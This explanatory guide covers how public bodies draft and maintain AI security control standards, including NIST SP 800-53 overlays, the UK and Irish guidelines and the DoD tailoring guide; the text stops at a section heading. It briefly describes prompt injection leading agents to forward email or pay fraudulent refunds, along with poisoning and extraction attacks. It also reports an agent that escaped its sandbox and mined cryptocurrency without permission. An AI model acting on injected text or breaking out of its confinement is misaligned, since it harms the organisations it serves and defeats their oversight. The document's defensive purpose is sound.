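# How public bodies write security control standards for AI systems and keep them current

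## What a security control is, and who writes standards for AI

A security control standard for AI is a published list of safeguards that an organisation must or should have in place when it builds or runs an AI system. National standards institutes, digital ministries and cyber security agencies write these lists, chiefly for government departments and their suppliers, though private firms often use them too. The main American list for ordinary computer systems dates from 2005. Much of what agencies now write for chatbots and AI agents (systems that take actions through tools or accounts as well as producing text) is adapted from older rules of this kind, as is most of the vocabulary.

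### Controls, catalogues, baselines

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that a standard requires or recommends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties security controls to the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of a system and its information. This means keeping secrets from leaking, records correct and the service running.

Least privilege, a rule found in almost every security standard, allows each user or program only the access it needs. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but cannot reconfigure the firewall, and a backup program can read files but cannot delete them.

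A control catalogue is a general list of controls from which organisations select. The best known is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, which is 492 pages long. Least privilege is entry AC-6 (AC stands for access control). According to the copy on a reference website, STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must limit the access of users, and of "processes acting on behalf of users", to what their assigned tasks require. The quoted phrase applies to AI agents, since an agent working through someone's email account is a process acting on behalf of a user.

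Enhancements follow the main entry and strengthen it. One of them, AC-6(2), requires people with access to sensitive security functions to use an ordinary account for everything else. NIST leaves a blank for the list of functions, called an organisation-defined parameter, as the copy in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE* shows, and each organisation fills it in. Another enhancement, AC-6(10), appears without a blank in a later edition of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*. Under it, organisations must prevent ordinary users from running privileged functions, such as switching off a security control or managing encryption keys.

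A US agency starts from a baseline rather than applying the whole catalogue. A baseline is the set of controls that NIST has chosen as the minimum for a class of systems. To find the right one, the agency rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, if someone altered it, or if the service stopped. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest applies to the whole system. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about housing benefit. A leak would do little harm because its source pages are public, and so would an outage because people can ring a helpline. But a tampered answer could leave a family unable to pay its rent. The agency would rate tampering moderate and the other two low, so the system would be moderate-impact.

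AC-6, the least-privilege control, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Drafters should notice this, because an agency that rates an AI assistant by the harmless pages it quotes, and overlooks the accounts it can use, will start from the low baseline and miss the control.

### Tailoring and overlays

Tailoring means adapting a control to a particular system by changing its wording, filling in its values or adding explanation. NIST also uses the word for adding and removing controls. For instance, an agency might accept a compensating control, which is a different safeguard used in place of one it cannot meet. If a supplier's product comes with a single all-powerful account, the compensating control could be to have a person approve each action before it happens.

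In its companion volume on baselines, NIST expects agencies to account for every control in the baseline they chose, and to record in the system's security plan why they dropped any. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, can also forbid them to tailor particular controls.

An overlay is published tailoring that adjusts a catalogue or baseline for one technology or use, so that everyone in the same position can reuse it. According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, overlay writers can start from a baseline or assemble a set of controls independently. An overlay for AI agents could keep the wording of AC-6, explain that every tool an agent can call counts as access, and fill the blank in AC-6(2) with a list suited to agents. NIST is developing overlays for five uses of AI, including chat assistants, single agents and groups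 of agents working together.

### Who has to obey

Nobody can tell from the wording of AC-6 who has to follow it, so drafters need to know what other source makes it binding.

A law comes from a legislature, and courts can enforce it. In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires federal agencies to protect their systems. A mandatory policy is an instruction from central government to its own departments, such as OMB's Circular A-130 on managing federal information. It doesn't bind private companies directly, though a contract may apply its terms to them. A technical standard states requirements precisely enough for someone to check them. It is binding when a law, policy or contract requires its use. The U.S. Department of Education, for example, explains in its 2023 access control standard that it must use the SP 800-53 catalogue because a shorter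 federal standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to do so.

A voluntary code has numbered requirements, much like a standard, but organisations choose whether to adopt it. Guidance offers explanation and advice, usually without any requirements.

One control can sit at several of these levels at once. AC-6, the control for least privilege, is part of a compulsory minimum for a moderate-impact federal system. It is optional for a bank or a charity, because NIST doesn't require non-government bodies to use its catalogue. The catalogue doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve its use. NIST doesn't require anyone to use its AI overlays, so a federal agency may have to apply least privilege to an AI agent but can ignore NIST's explanation of how to do it.

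Drafters use a few verbs to show how binding each provision is. "Must" and "shall" mark requirements. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can decline, preferably with a reason it could defend, and "may" marks something possible or permitted. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". Nobody has to adopt the code, but a company that skips a "shall" cannot honestly claim to follow it.

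The choice of verb can also show how much a requirement is worth. The Government Security Group, which publishes security policy for UK departments, states on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that all government AI must be secure and resilient, and that it should comply with the government's Secure by Design principles and its Cyber Security Standard. "Must" is used for an aim too general for an inspector to check, while "should" is used for the documents an inspector could check against, though other policies may make those documents binding.

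### What is different about AI

The UK government justified a separate code for AI by arguing that AI differs from other software in ways that include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. How much of an older catalogue of controls a drafter can keep depends on how much AI really differs.

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, and a reviewer can often find the line that causes a fault. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the output fits the examples well enough, and a reviewer cannot read those numbers as rules or correct them one at a time. Someone can therefore change a model's behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. The UK code says developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so its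 requirement is modest. Developers who train on public data must document where they got it, so that when someone reports a poisoned source they can check whether they used it.

Language models bring a further difficulty because they receive the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved web page or email as one run of text. In ordinary software, designers can keep commands separate from the data those commands act on. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as input and makes it act against its operator's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside a document or web page that the model was only supposed to read. Developers train models to favour the operator's text, but this preference can fail, as other learned behaviour can.

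An attacker can also steal a model, either by taking its weights or by building a close imitation from its answers. Someone who can alter the weights can change how the system behaves without touching the surrounding program. Under the UK code, developers must give confidential weights proportionate protection and publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches once a file has changed, so a recipient can check whether a copy is genuine.

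Injected instructions are more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent may act on them, for example by sending a payment, while the chatbot only produces a bad paragraph. The UK code applies an older control, least privilege, to AI almost unchanged. Where a system interacts with other systems or data sources, its developers and operators must limit its permissions to what its function requires, and must assess the risk of granting them. Least privilege does not prevent injection, but it limits what a successful injection can reach. An agent that drafts replies to benefit claimants, for example, has to read the case file and save a draft, but it does not have to change anyone's bank details. If its account cannot change them, a malicious letter cannot make the agent do so.

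AC-6 is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, though, because it ties access to assigned tasks. A payroll clerk's tasks stay much the same from month to month, while an agent gets a new task with every request. If the operator grants everything that any request might need, the agent has very wide access and the operator can still claim to have met the control. NIST wrote the control's wording for users and processes, and it does not settle whether "necessary" means necessary for the agent or for its current task, so anyone drafting a version for agents has to decide.

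NIST treats the security of AI systems as closely bound up with that of the computers and networks they run on. A stolen administrator's password, for example, exposes a model as readily as a database. The UK government likewise presents its AI code as an addendum to its code for software in general. The two governments disagree less about substance than their choice of documents suggests. The UK government also warns, as older catalogues do not, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied the controls.

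### The public bodies and their powers

NIST writes more of this material than anyone else, but it can require almost no one to follow it. Under FISMA, it must develop security standards for federal systems. The Secretary of Commerce makes standards binding, and OMB tells agencies to follow them. NIST does not inspect agencies or fine companies.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must carry out, typically by a deadline. The directives do not apply to private companies or the military. An executive order of June 2026 gave CISA more work on AI. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the work for the agencies involved includes new security guidance and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software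 vulnerabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order's framework under which AI companies would disclose their models to the government is voluntary.

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the consultation behind the AI code, which later became the starting point for a European standard. As a ministry, DSIT can propose legislation, but the code is voluntary. The Government Digital Service, now part of DSIT, has a Government AI Security Team that provides governance, advice and consultancy across government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the country's technical authority on cyber security. It is not a regulator, and its influence comes from its credibility. In November 2023 it published guidelines for secure AI development,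 which 19 international partners endorsed.

Ireland has a separate body, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises public bodies and publishes baseline security standards for them. Any powers it has to compel compliance come from Irish legislation that implements European Union law on network security. The Australian Signals Directorate, which combines signals intelligence with cyber security, maintains Australia's Information Security Manual. The manual binds Australian government bodies because the government's protective security policy requires them to apply it.

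The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a membership organisation in which companies, public authorities and researchers agree on technical standards. It cannot force anyone to follow these standards, but they can become compulsory in practice when a law refers to them or a buyer writes them into a contract.

### From "AI" to "SI" in US federal documents

Anyone searching for American material now has to use two sets of terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in federal correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts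 keep their wording until formally amended.

The new term covers the same systems as the old one, because the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. The new term is confusing because the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, whereas the federal term "SI" also covers a simple program that predicts late tax returns. The definition may still change. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislative language for a new one.

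NIST changed its topic page within a day. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it links to an AI Risk Management Framework that has kept its name. On 20 October, NIST also renamed its overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). It did not change its earlier documents, so the project page lists a use case called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI" and offers an outline on the same subject that still has "Predictive AI" in its title.

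Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, also found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, so a company that supplies both governments will encounter both terms.

In SP 800-53, SI already stands for a family of controls, System and Information Integrity, numbered from SI-1 upwards. An "SI control" in an American document may now mean either a safeguard for an AI system or a rule about spam filtering, so drafters should write out the full term.

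## Choosing the form, scope and force of the standard

Before writing any controls, a drafter has to decide what kind of document to produce, which systems and people it covers, and whether anyone has to follow it. These decisions depend more on what the organisations it covers already do about security than on AI.

### Four forms

A stand-alone standard puts everything about AI security in one document, as the UK government did with its code and ETSI did with the European standard developed from it. A developer who has never used a security catalogue can read it in an afternoon, and a buyer in another country can cite it in a contract. But most of the security an AI system needs is ordinary security, such as access control, logging and patching. The drafter must either repeat the existing rules for these and update the copies whenever the originals change, or assume that readers already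 follow them. A new standard also has no trained assessors at first.

An overlay avoids much of the repetition. NIST argues for overlays in *COSAiS Use Cases* on the grounds that many organisations already apply SP 800-53 and have processes for planning its controls and checking whether they work. An assessor who knows how to test least privilege only has to learn what counts as access for an AI agent. But an overlay is of little use to anyone who doesn't know the underlying catalogue. A six-person AI company new to SP 800-53 would have to study it to find out what the overlay changes.

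A government with a binding security manual can also add AI controls to it, as the Australian Signals Directorate does. The new controls then bind everyone the manual binds, and whoever checks compliance with the manual checks them too. But the drafter has to accept the manual's format and its owner's judgement, and AI teams have to find the few entries meant for them among hundreds of others. Agencies also have to comply with wording that nobody has tried out.

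The fourth form is a set of plain-language guidelines with a table that maps each one to a control in a framework already used to assess organisations. The drafter does not need to have the framework changed, and readers can reuse evidence they have already collected. However, readers may assume that passing a mapped control means they have followed the guideline. The table shows only where the guideline's subject belongs in the framework, and an organisation can pass the existing control without doing what the guideline adds.

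If organisations already share a control catalogue, the drafter should start from it. Whether to write an overlay, an insertion or a mapping then depends mostly on who controls the catalogue and who checks compliance. A stand-alone standard is the only practical choice when there is no shared catalogue.

### Ireland's mapped guidelines

Ireland chose the fourth form. On 30 June 2026 the Irish NCSC published a risk assessment and a set of guidelines for public bodies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026). These documents replaced earlier guidance on generative AI, which the NCSC now marks as deprecated.

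To prepare its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment*, the NCSC (2026) reviewed existing standards and threat reports, surveyed public bodies and interviewed some of them. Of the 77 people surveyed, 12 replied, from eight departments and four agencies. Nine of the 12 had AI policies and some basic security controls, and 11 were worried about "shadow AI", meaning staff using unapproved tools. Twelve replies are too few to show how common these practices and concerns are across the Irish public sector, and people who answer a survey about AI security probably work in places that take it seriously. The survey is more useful as a record of what future readers wanted, which included help with buying AI, a list of approved tools and a checklist of "must have" security controls.

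The NCSC's guidelines, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, spread seven principles over the five phases of a system's life and give project teams nearly 80 questions to work through instead of a checklist.

| Phase | Principle, in short | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Informed design and awareness of risk | Did the team set security requirements before choosing a vendor? |
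| Development | 2. Identify, secure and trace all assets | Is there a current record of datasets, models, prompts and connectors, with owners? |
| Development | 3. Security controls and supply chain | Do supplier agreements limit the use of the organisation's data for training? |
| Deployment | 4. Testing and validation | Does the test plan cover prompt injection where it is relevant? |
| Deployment | 5. Oversight and transparency | Do trained, named staff have the access and authority to override the system? |
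| Maintenance | 6. Monitoring and rapid response | Does monitoring detect changes in performance, with set thresholds for alerts? |
| End of life | 7. Safe retirement | Has the team revoked every credential and service account? |

Two worked examples show how much the controls can differ. A department of about 500 staff buys a browser-based assistant that sees only what people type, paste or upload. The department writes an acceptable use policy, puts the assistant behind its normal login, checks the vendor's security certificates and runs a four-week pilot. Every month it checks that no update has cancelled its opt-out from model training. A large department builds a chatbot for the public. It separates the public part from the internal one, keeps live case files out of both, pays outsiders to attack the system and tests a kill switch for each part.

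The guidelines are meant to connect to CyFun (short for Cyber Fundamentals), a security framework from Belgium. Romania has adopted it too, according to the Government of Ireland's *New guidance and Cyber Fundamentals framework aim to simplify obligations*. CyFun builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and has three levels, called Basic, Important and Essential. The NCSC has mapped its seven principles to CyFun, along with the 13 principles and 72 actions of the ETSI standard, but the guidelines include only a sample row of the mapping.

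That row links the questions on training to three CyFun controls, PR.AT-01, PR.AT-02 and GV.RR-04, and to ETSI's first principle. The framework doesn't cover whether staff must complete AI training before they get access, or whether the organisation regularly refreshes that training, so a last column, headed "AI-specific extensions", adds both. Drafters who copy this form should include that column, because an organisation could satisfy PR.AT-01, which concerns general security awareness, with an annual phishing course that teaches staff nothing about AI. The NCSC concluded from the exercise that frameworks such as CyFun may need additional AI controls.

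The NCSC planned to publish the full mapping later, along with an Excel workbook for recording a project team's evidence, decisions, risks and owners. In late June 2026 it marked both as "coming soon" on a web page also called *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. Neither was on the NCSC's list of guidance on 10 August, six weeks after the launch. Until they appear, Irish public bodies have a sensible set of questions but lack the mapping and workbook that would save them work.

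The assessments may also not be fully in place yet. On the same web page, the NCSC describes CyFun's controls as those an organisation "is already assessed against", but in the risk assessment it expects certification to become available in Ireland only in 2027. Public bodies already have an older form for assessing themselves against the NCSC's Baseline Standards, which also draw on NIST's framework, so the ideas won't be new to them. A drafter elsewhere should check that assessments are taking place before relying on them.

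### The US Defense Department's tailoring guide

The US Department of Defense (DoD) adapted an approval process for AI, as well as a list of controls. No DoD system may operate until a senior official has reviewed the evidence about its security and accepted the remaining risk. This decision is called an authorisation to operate, and the process that leads to it is the Risk Management Framework. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, first issued in July 2024 and revised in July 2025, explains how to take an AI system through this process.

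The guide divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer (the servers, storage and networks that host it) and the AI model. The infrastructure goes through the full process and needs an authorisation. The model doesn't need one of its own. A team assesses it under a lighter procedure called Assess Only and adds the results to the infrastructure's file. Putting a new model on an approved system therefore doesn't usually require a new authorisation, although the official can insist on one.

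This could save months of paperwork for an organisation that changes models several times a year. But it relies heavily on someone correctly judging that the new model hasn't changed the risk, and the department concedes there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough.

The 47-page guide has four sections, which cover scope, rating the harm a breach could do, security work in each phase of a system's life, and authorisation. The most useful part for other drafters is Appendix B, which has a pair of tables for each of four stages: design, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. One table in each pair matches threats to general remedies. Most of the threats come from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI. The other table lists security controls, numbered as in SP 800-53, and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model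 or both. The design table lists 15 controls and the monitoring table five, while the development list spans eight pages.

The tables are a good start on an overlay but not a complete one, because the department seldom explains what a control means for a model. For example, AC-6 (Least Privilege) has a cross in both columns, but the department doesn't say how it applies to an agent whose tasks keep changing. PE-10 (Emergency Shutoff) has a cross for models too, although in SP 800-53 that control is about cutting the power to equipment. The department may have meant a way to disable the model, but it doesn't say so.

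The department describes the guide as tailoring guidance and best practice, and lets teams choose which of the listed controls suit them. Authorisation is compulsory, though, so a team that skips a control may have to defend the choice to the official who decides whether its system can run. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the department wants organisations to use it when they upgrade those systems and in their annual reviews of controls.

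### Which systems to cover

A drafter can write one list of controls for all AI or, as NIST plans to do with its overlays, a separate list for each kind. Predictive AI estimates something from past data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. Separate lists make sense because the threats differ. A loan-scoring model that takes numbers from a form faces little risk from prompt injection, but poisoned training data could ruin it. For an office that rents a chatbot and does no training itself, the greater risks are in what the chatbot reads and what staff paste into it. However, separate lists take longer to write, and a system that scores loans and then writes emails to the applicants would fall under more than one.

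The Irish NCSC wrote one list of controls for all AI and told public bodies to apply it in proportion to their risk. The guidelines are weakest on agents, which the NCSC singles out as an emerging risk in the risk assessment. It describes a scenario in which a criminal takes over agents that process tax returns and uses them to pay out fraudulent refunds. But neither worked example in the guidelines includes an agent. One is an assistant that cannot open a mailbox, and the other is a chatbot that only gives information and directs people to the right service. A department planning to let an agent change records therefore has no example to follow, although this is where it most needs one.

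Which requirements are relevant to an organisation depends on whether it builds or buys its AI. A department that rents a finished product cannot apply a rule about securing the training data, and a rule about checking the vendor's certificates is of little use to one that builds its own. Many systems fall in between, such as a rented model that a department connects to its own documents. The simplest solution is to label each requirement as applying to builders, buyers or both, and to say which label covers an organisation that adapts someone else's model.

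Deciding whether a standard should cover research is harder. The UK code leaves out systems that academics build and test purely for research and don't intend to deploy. The DoD expects research and prototype systems to need strong controls on access and configuration. An exemption spares researchers from writing security plans for experiments that may last a week, but experiments can cause damage. The NCSC describes a 2025 case in which an agent broke out of its development sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and began mining cryptocurrency without permission. An exemption for "research" would have covered that agent. A safer exemption would apply only while a system handles no real personal data and isn't connected to the internet or live services.

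### Who carries the duties

The UK code divides responsibility among developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy it; data custodians, who control access to the data and maintain its integrity; and end users. Naming the roles prevents each party from assuming that another is handling a task such as logging. This division works best when every requirement names one responsible role, even if others have to help.

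One organisation can hold several roles. The Irish department that bought its assistant is an operator, and its vendor is the developer. The department that builds its own chatbot is both, and probably also the data custodian. If the definition of "developer" includes adapting a model, the drafter should specify in it how much adaptation counts. Otherwise, suppliers and customers will each interpret it in their own favour. Retraining a model on an agency's letters clearly counts. Writing a page of standing instructions for it might not, though careless instructions could do as much harm.

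End users should get few duties, and only ones they can carry out. In the Irish NCSC's example of the bought assistant, staff learn that an uploaded file may contain hidden text with malicious instructions, and the department tells them to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected. Few staff can inspect hidden text, but the operator could strip it out automatically, so the duty should fall on the operator. The DoD goes further and makes "data subjects", the people whose data a system uses, responsible for following law and policy when they collect and use data and models, even though some of them may not know that the system exists.

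### Voluntary or mandatory

A government can publish and correct a voluntary document without legislation. Organisations that want help get it sooner, and drafters find out which requirements are unworkable before anyone faces a penalty. But organisations with little interest in security can ignore the document, and following it may not protect those that do. The NCSC says its guidelines are not regulatory direction or approval and leaves organisations "solely responsible" for their decisions.

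A mandatory standard applies even to organisations that would not adopt it voluntarily, but it needs a legal basis, wording precise enough to enforce, people to check compliance and a way to handle exceptions. It can also take a long time to introduce. The European Union's NIS2 directive sets security obligations for organisations in 18 critical sectors, and member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law. *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the European Commission decided in July 2026 to take Ireland to court for not having done so. *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (Irish Legal News) reports that the Irish government has approved the publication of a bill that would implement the directive and put the NCSC on a statutory footing. If the NCSC had waited for that law before giving any advice on AI, public bodies would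 have had nothing newer than the guidance it withdrew.

Voluntary documents can gradually become binding, and CyFun is an example. In *Cyber Fundamentals*, the NCSC describes the framework as optional and says that using it creates no legal presumption of compliance with NIS2. But the NCSC also expects CyFun to inform the regulations that will set out detailed duties under the new law, and the authority that will supervise public administration proposes to make it the preferred approach. Public bodies could still use another standard, but they would have to justify it to a supervisor who expected CyFun, and most will probably decide this isn't worth the effort.

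Contracts can have the same effect, and a buyer may copy the wording into one before drafters get another chance to fix it. In a voluntary document, drafters should write "shall" only where they would be content for an inspector to enforce the requirement.

### How these choices go wrong

Standards often make people do the same work twice. The Irish department in the first example has to complete the public expenditure department's decision framework and planning canvas, a data protection assessment, and a risk classification under the EU AI Act before it starts security work on the assistant it bought. Several of these require the same information, such as who owns the system and what data it uses. The NCSC reduces the burden a little by asking whether the team has finished the other forms rather than repeating their questions. A drafter can do better by stating which existing evidence an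 assessor will accept for each requirement.

Broad and narrow definitions of an AI system can both leave doubt about what a standard covers. The DoD's definition includes any software that solves tasks requiring human-like "perception, cognition, planning, learning" or one of several other abilities. That arguably includes a spreadsheet that works out a staff rota, since doing so takes some planning. Under the NCSC's narrower definition, an AI system "infers from inputs how to generate outputs". This excludes formulas that a person typed in, but someone could still argue about whether it covers a trend line that the spreadsheet fits by itself.

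A definition can also be too narrow. A standard that covers only "models that generate content" would include an agent's text but might exclude the software that carries out the agent's decisions. An agent's connectors, service accounts and credentials also belong in the definition of an AI system, since the NCSC lists them among the assets an organisation must protect.

The third failure is to assume basic security that the organisation lacks. The NCSC designed its guidelines to be accessible to small public bodies without AI specialists, but it also asks about tamper-proof access logs, separate development environments and independent attack testing. An organisation without a list of its ordinary computer systems cannot keep a good list of its AI systems. To address this, the NCSC recommends that public bodies apply the guidelines within a wider framework such as CyFun. A drafter could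 also list the essential security measures on the first page and say what an organisation may not do with AI until it has them.

### A procedure for choosing

Suppose a Ministry of Fisheries has 1,200 staff and four small agencies. It has bought a writing assistant, its statisticians have built a model that predicts which boats to inspect, and its licensing office wants an agent that can amend licence records. A drafter there could ask five questions in this order.

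1. *What does someone already check?* National auditors assess each agency every year against a general security framework that the ministry cannot change. The ministry therefore can't insert new controls, and it has no assessors for a stand-alone standard. It should write guidelines and map them to the framework, with extra AI requirements where the framework falls short.
2. *Are the basics in place?* In the last audit, two agencies had no list of their systems and let staff log in with only a password. Those two can't use agents until they fix both problems.
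3. *Which systems count?* The ministry covers any software that learned its behaviour from data, together with the accounts and tools it can use. This takes in all three systems and leaves out the spreadsheet of formulas that calculates fishing quotas.
4. *Who can carry out each duty?* The vendor is the developer of the assistant and the ministry is its operator. The statisticians are both developer and operator of their model. The licensing office is the custodian of the licence records, so it decides which fields the agent may change.
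5. *What has to be binding, and who can make it so?* The ministry's top official can bind staff and agencies with an internal policy, without any new law. The rules for the agent are mandatory from the start, including one that a person must approve every change to a licence. The advice on the writing assistant stays voluntary for a year while the ministry finds out which parts people can follow.

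The ministry should publish the mapping on the same day as the guidelines, even if that delays both, because the auditors will work from the mapping.

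## Turning threats into written controls

Once drafters have settled the form and scope of a standard, they have to choose its controls. They can start from the attacks and record which control counters each one. This record lets them tell a supplier why a control is there and check whether the standard covers a new attack, which they may be unable to do if they simply collect good security advice. NIST is starting from attacks in writing its AI overlays, and it has published enough of its working for others to copy the method and see where it goes wrong.

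### Starting from a list of attacks

A taxonomy of attacks sorts them into kinds and gives each kind a name, a description and usually a number. NIST's overlay drafters use the taxonomy in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI, then groups them mainly by the attacker's goal, such as stopping the system, making its output wrong or extracting private information.

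The predictive half has 15 numbered attacks. In evasion (NISTAML.022), an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, for example by changing a stop sign so that a car identifies it as a speed limit sign. In model extraction (NISTAML.031), an attacker learns about a model's inner workings by sending it carefully chosen queries.

Drafters can use the numbers to check off attacks, but one number can cover several harms. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under three attacker goals. Injected text can stop an assistant from using its search tool, make it misreport a source, or make it forward someone's private email to a stranger. A control that blocks outgoing email addresses only the last of these harms.

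The taxonomy also covers known defences and their limits, but deliberately leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept. It excludes failures that involve no attacker, so a drafter guarding against an agent that deletes files by mistake needs another source. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents.

### NIST's drafting procedure

*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes the method in general terms. In January, NIST (2026) added detail with an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, which it presents as an incomplete discussion draft. Together, the two documents describe a five-step procedure.

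1. *Describe the use.* Drafters write down what the system does, who hosts the model and where its data comes from, because these facts decide which attacks are possible.
2. *Pick the attacks.* They go through the taxonomy and keep the attacks that could happen in this use and would do real harm.
3. *Map each attack to existing controls.* For model poisoning, in which someone corrupts the model itself, Pillitteri and Vassilev list 11 candidates from SP 800-53 and leave the list open. Least privilege is one, since it reduces the number of people who can alter the model. Integrity checks are another, since they can show that someone has altered it.
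4. *Mark the controls that organisations should already have.* NIST uses its moderate baseline for this. Drafters can then leave most of these controls out, although NIST keeps some whose meaning for AI needs explaining.
5. *Tailor what is left.* Drafters adapt these controls to the use they described in the first step.

An organisation that adopts the overlay then compares it with the controls it already has. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that organisations don't apply every control to every part of a system. For instance, a department may scan all its laptops for malicious code but not the research server that holds its model files.

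Mapping takes the most judgement, but drafters can build on existing work. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, an open software security community, links 51 weaknesses in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. It is a good place to start if local auditors don't use SP 800-53. The drafter still has to read each linked control, because a link may show only that the weakness and the control share a subject.

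### What the overlays cover and assume

Of the five overlays that NIST plans, it had published an outline for only one by late October 2026.

The generative overlay covers assistants that an organisation's staff use to summarise documents or analyse data. The predictive overlay has two scenarios. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict which machine will fail. In the other, it uses job applications to predict which candidates will do well. The pairing is useful because the organisation owns the sensors, while the applications come from strangers, so an attacker can reach the recruitment model by applying for a job.

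Two further overlays cover single agents and groups of agents, and NIST intends to publish them in one volume. The last overlay, for AI developers, will connect SP 800-53 to NIST's existing practices for building generative models securely and managing the risk of their misuse.

In every overlay, NIST assumes that the system is moderate-impact and the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlays short, since NIST doesn't have to repeat the rules on passwords and backups. But an agency that rated its system low and then followed the overlay would have no instruction, for example, to apply separation of duties (AC-05), which stops one person from both making and approving a change. That control is in the moderate baseline but not the low one, and NIST doesn't mention it in the outline.

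NIST has asked for alternatives and says it will revisit the assumption. Drafters elsewhere could list the assumed controls at the front of the standard so that readers can check them.

Each control in the outline follows a template. The entry for SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration (the theft of data by sending it out of the system), shows how it works:

- *Baseline.* NIST records whether the control is in the moderate baseline. This one isn't.
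- *Lifecycle phase.* The choices are training, deployment, maintenance and "continuous". This control applies to deployment and maintenance.
- *Assumptions.* NIST expects ordinary IT measures to prevent much of this theft while developers are still building and training the model.
- *Tailoring.* NIST explains that attackers can draw out training data through a model's normal use, and suggests testing for this more often where the data is sensitive.
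- *Attack identifier.* The entry gives the numbers for model extraction and three related attacks on privacy.

A drafter can add the attack identifier in seconds, and suppliers can use it to see why a control is there. The template has no fields for the risk that remains once the control is working or for who is responsible for it.

### The 11 worked controls

NIST worked through 11 controls in the outline to show the level of detail it has in mind, and named 48 more that it might include. In the table, targeted poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model fails on particular inputs.

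| Control | In moderate baseline? | What NIST adds, in short | Attacks NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Limit the access of services, models and pipelines as well as people | Data and model poisoning |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Record machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings | Targeted and model poisoning |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Expect small changes to alter a model's behaviour | Evasion |
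| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scan at set moments and include AI components | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Track weaknesses in models, datasets and tools | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Measure resilience to known attacks | Evasion |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems | Evasion |
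| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring (denial of service) | No | Watch for abnormal queries and runaway retraining | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Test whether queries can extract training data | Model extraction, other privacy attacks |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Check incoming data for system commands | Model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Watch for attempts to poison, evade or copy the model | Model extraction |

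Five of the 11 controls are already in the moderate baseline. NIST doesn't rewrite the requirement in any of the 11. It changes only the discussion, which is the explanatory text under a control, except in RA-05, where it also fills in a parameter.

Comparing the last column with the taxonomy shows that ten of the 15 predictive attacks have at least one control and five have none. One of the five is the energy-latency attack, in which someone slows the system down by sending inputs that need unusually heavy computation. This gap is odd because SC-05(03) addresses exactly that kind of problem, yet NIST links it only to model extraction. That link makes some sense, since someone copying a model may also send a great many queries, but the link to energy-latency attacks is more obvious.

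NIST may well close these gaps with its 48 further candidates. Other drafters can run the same check on their own lists before sharing them.

### Two controls before and after tailoring

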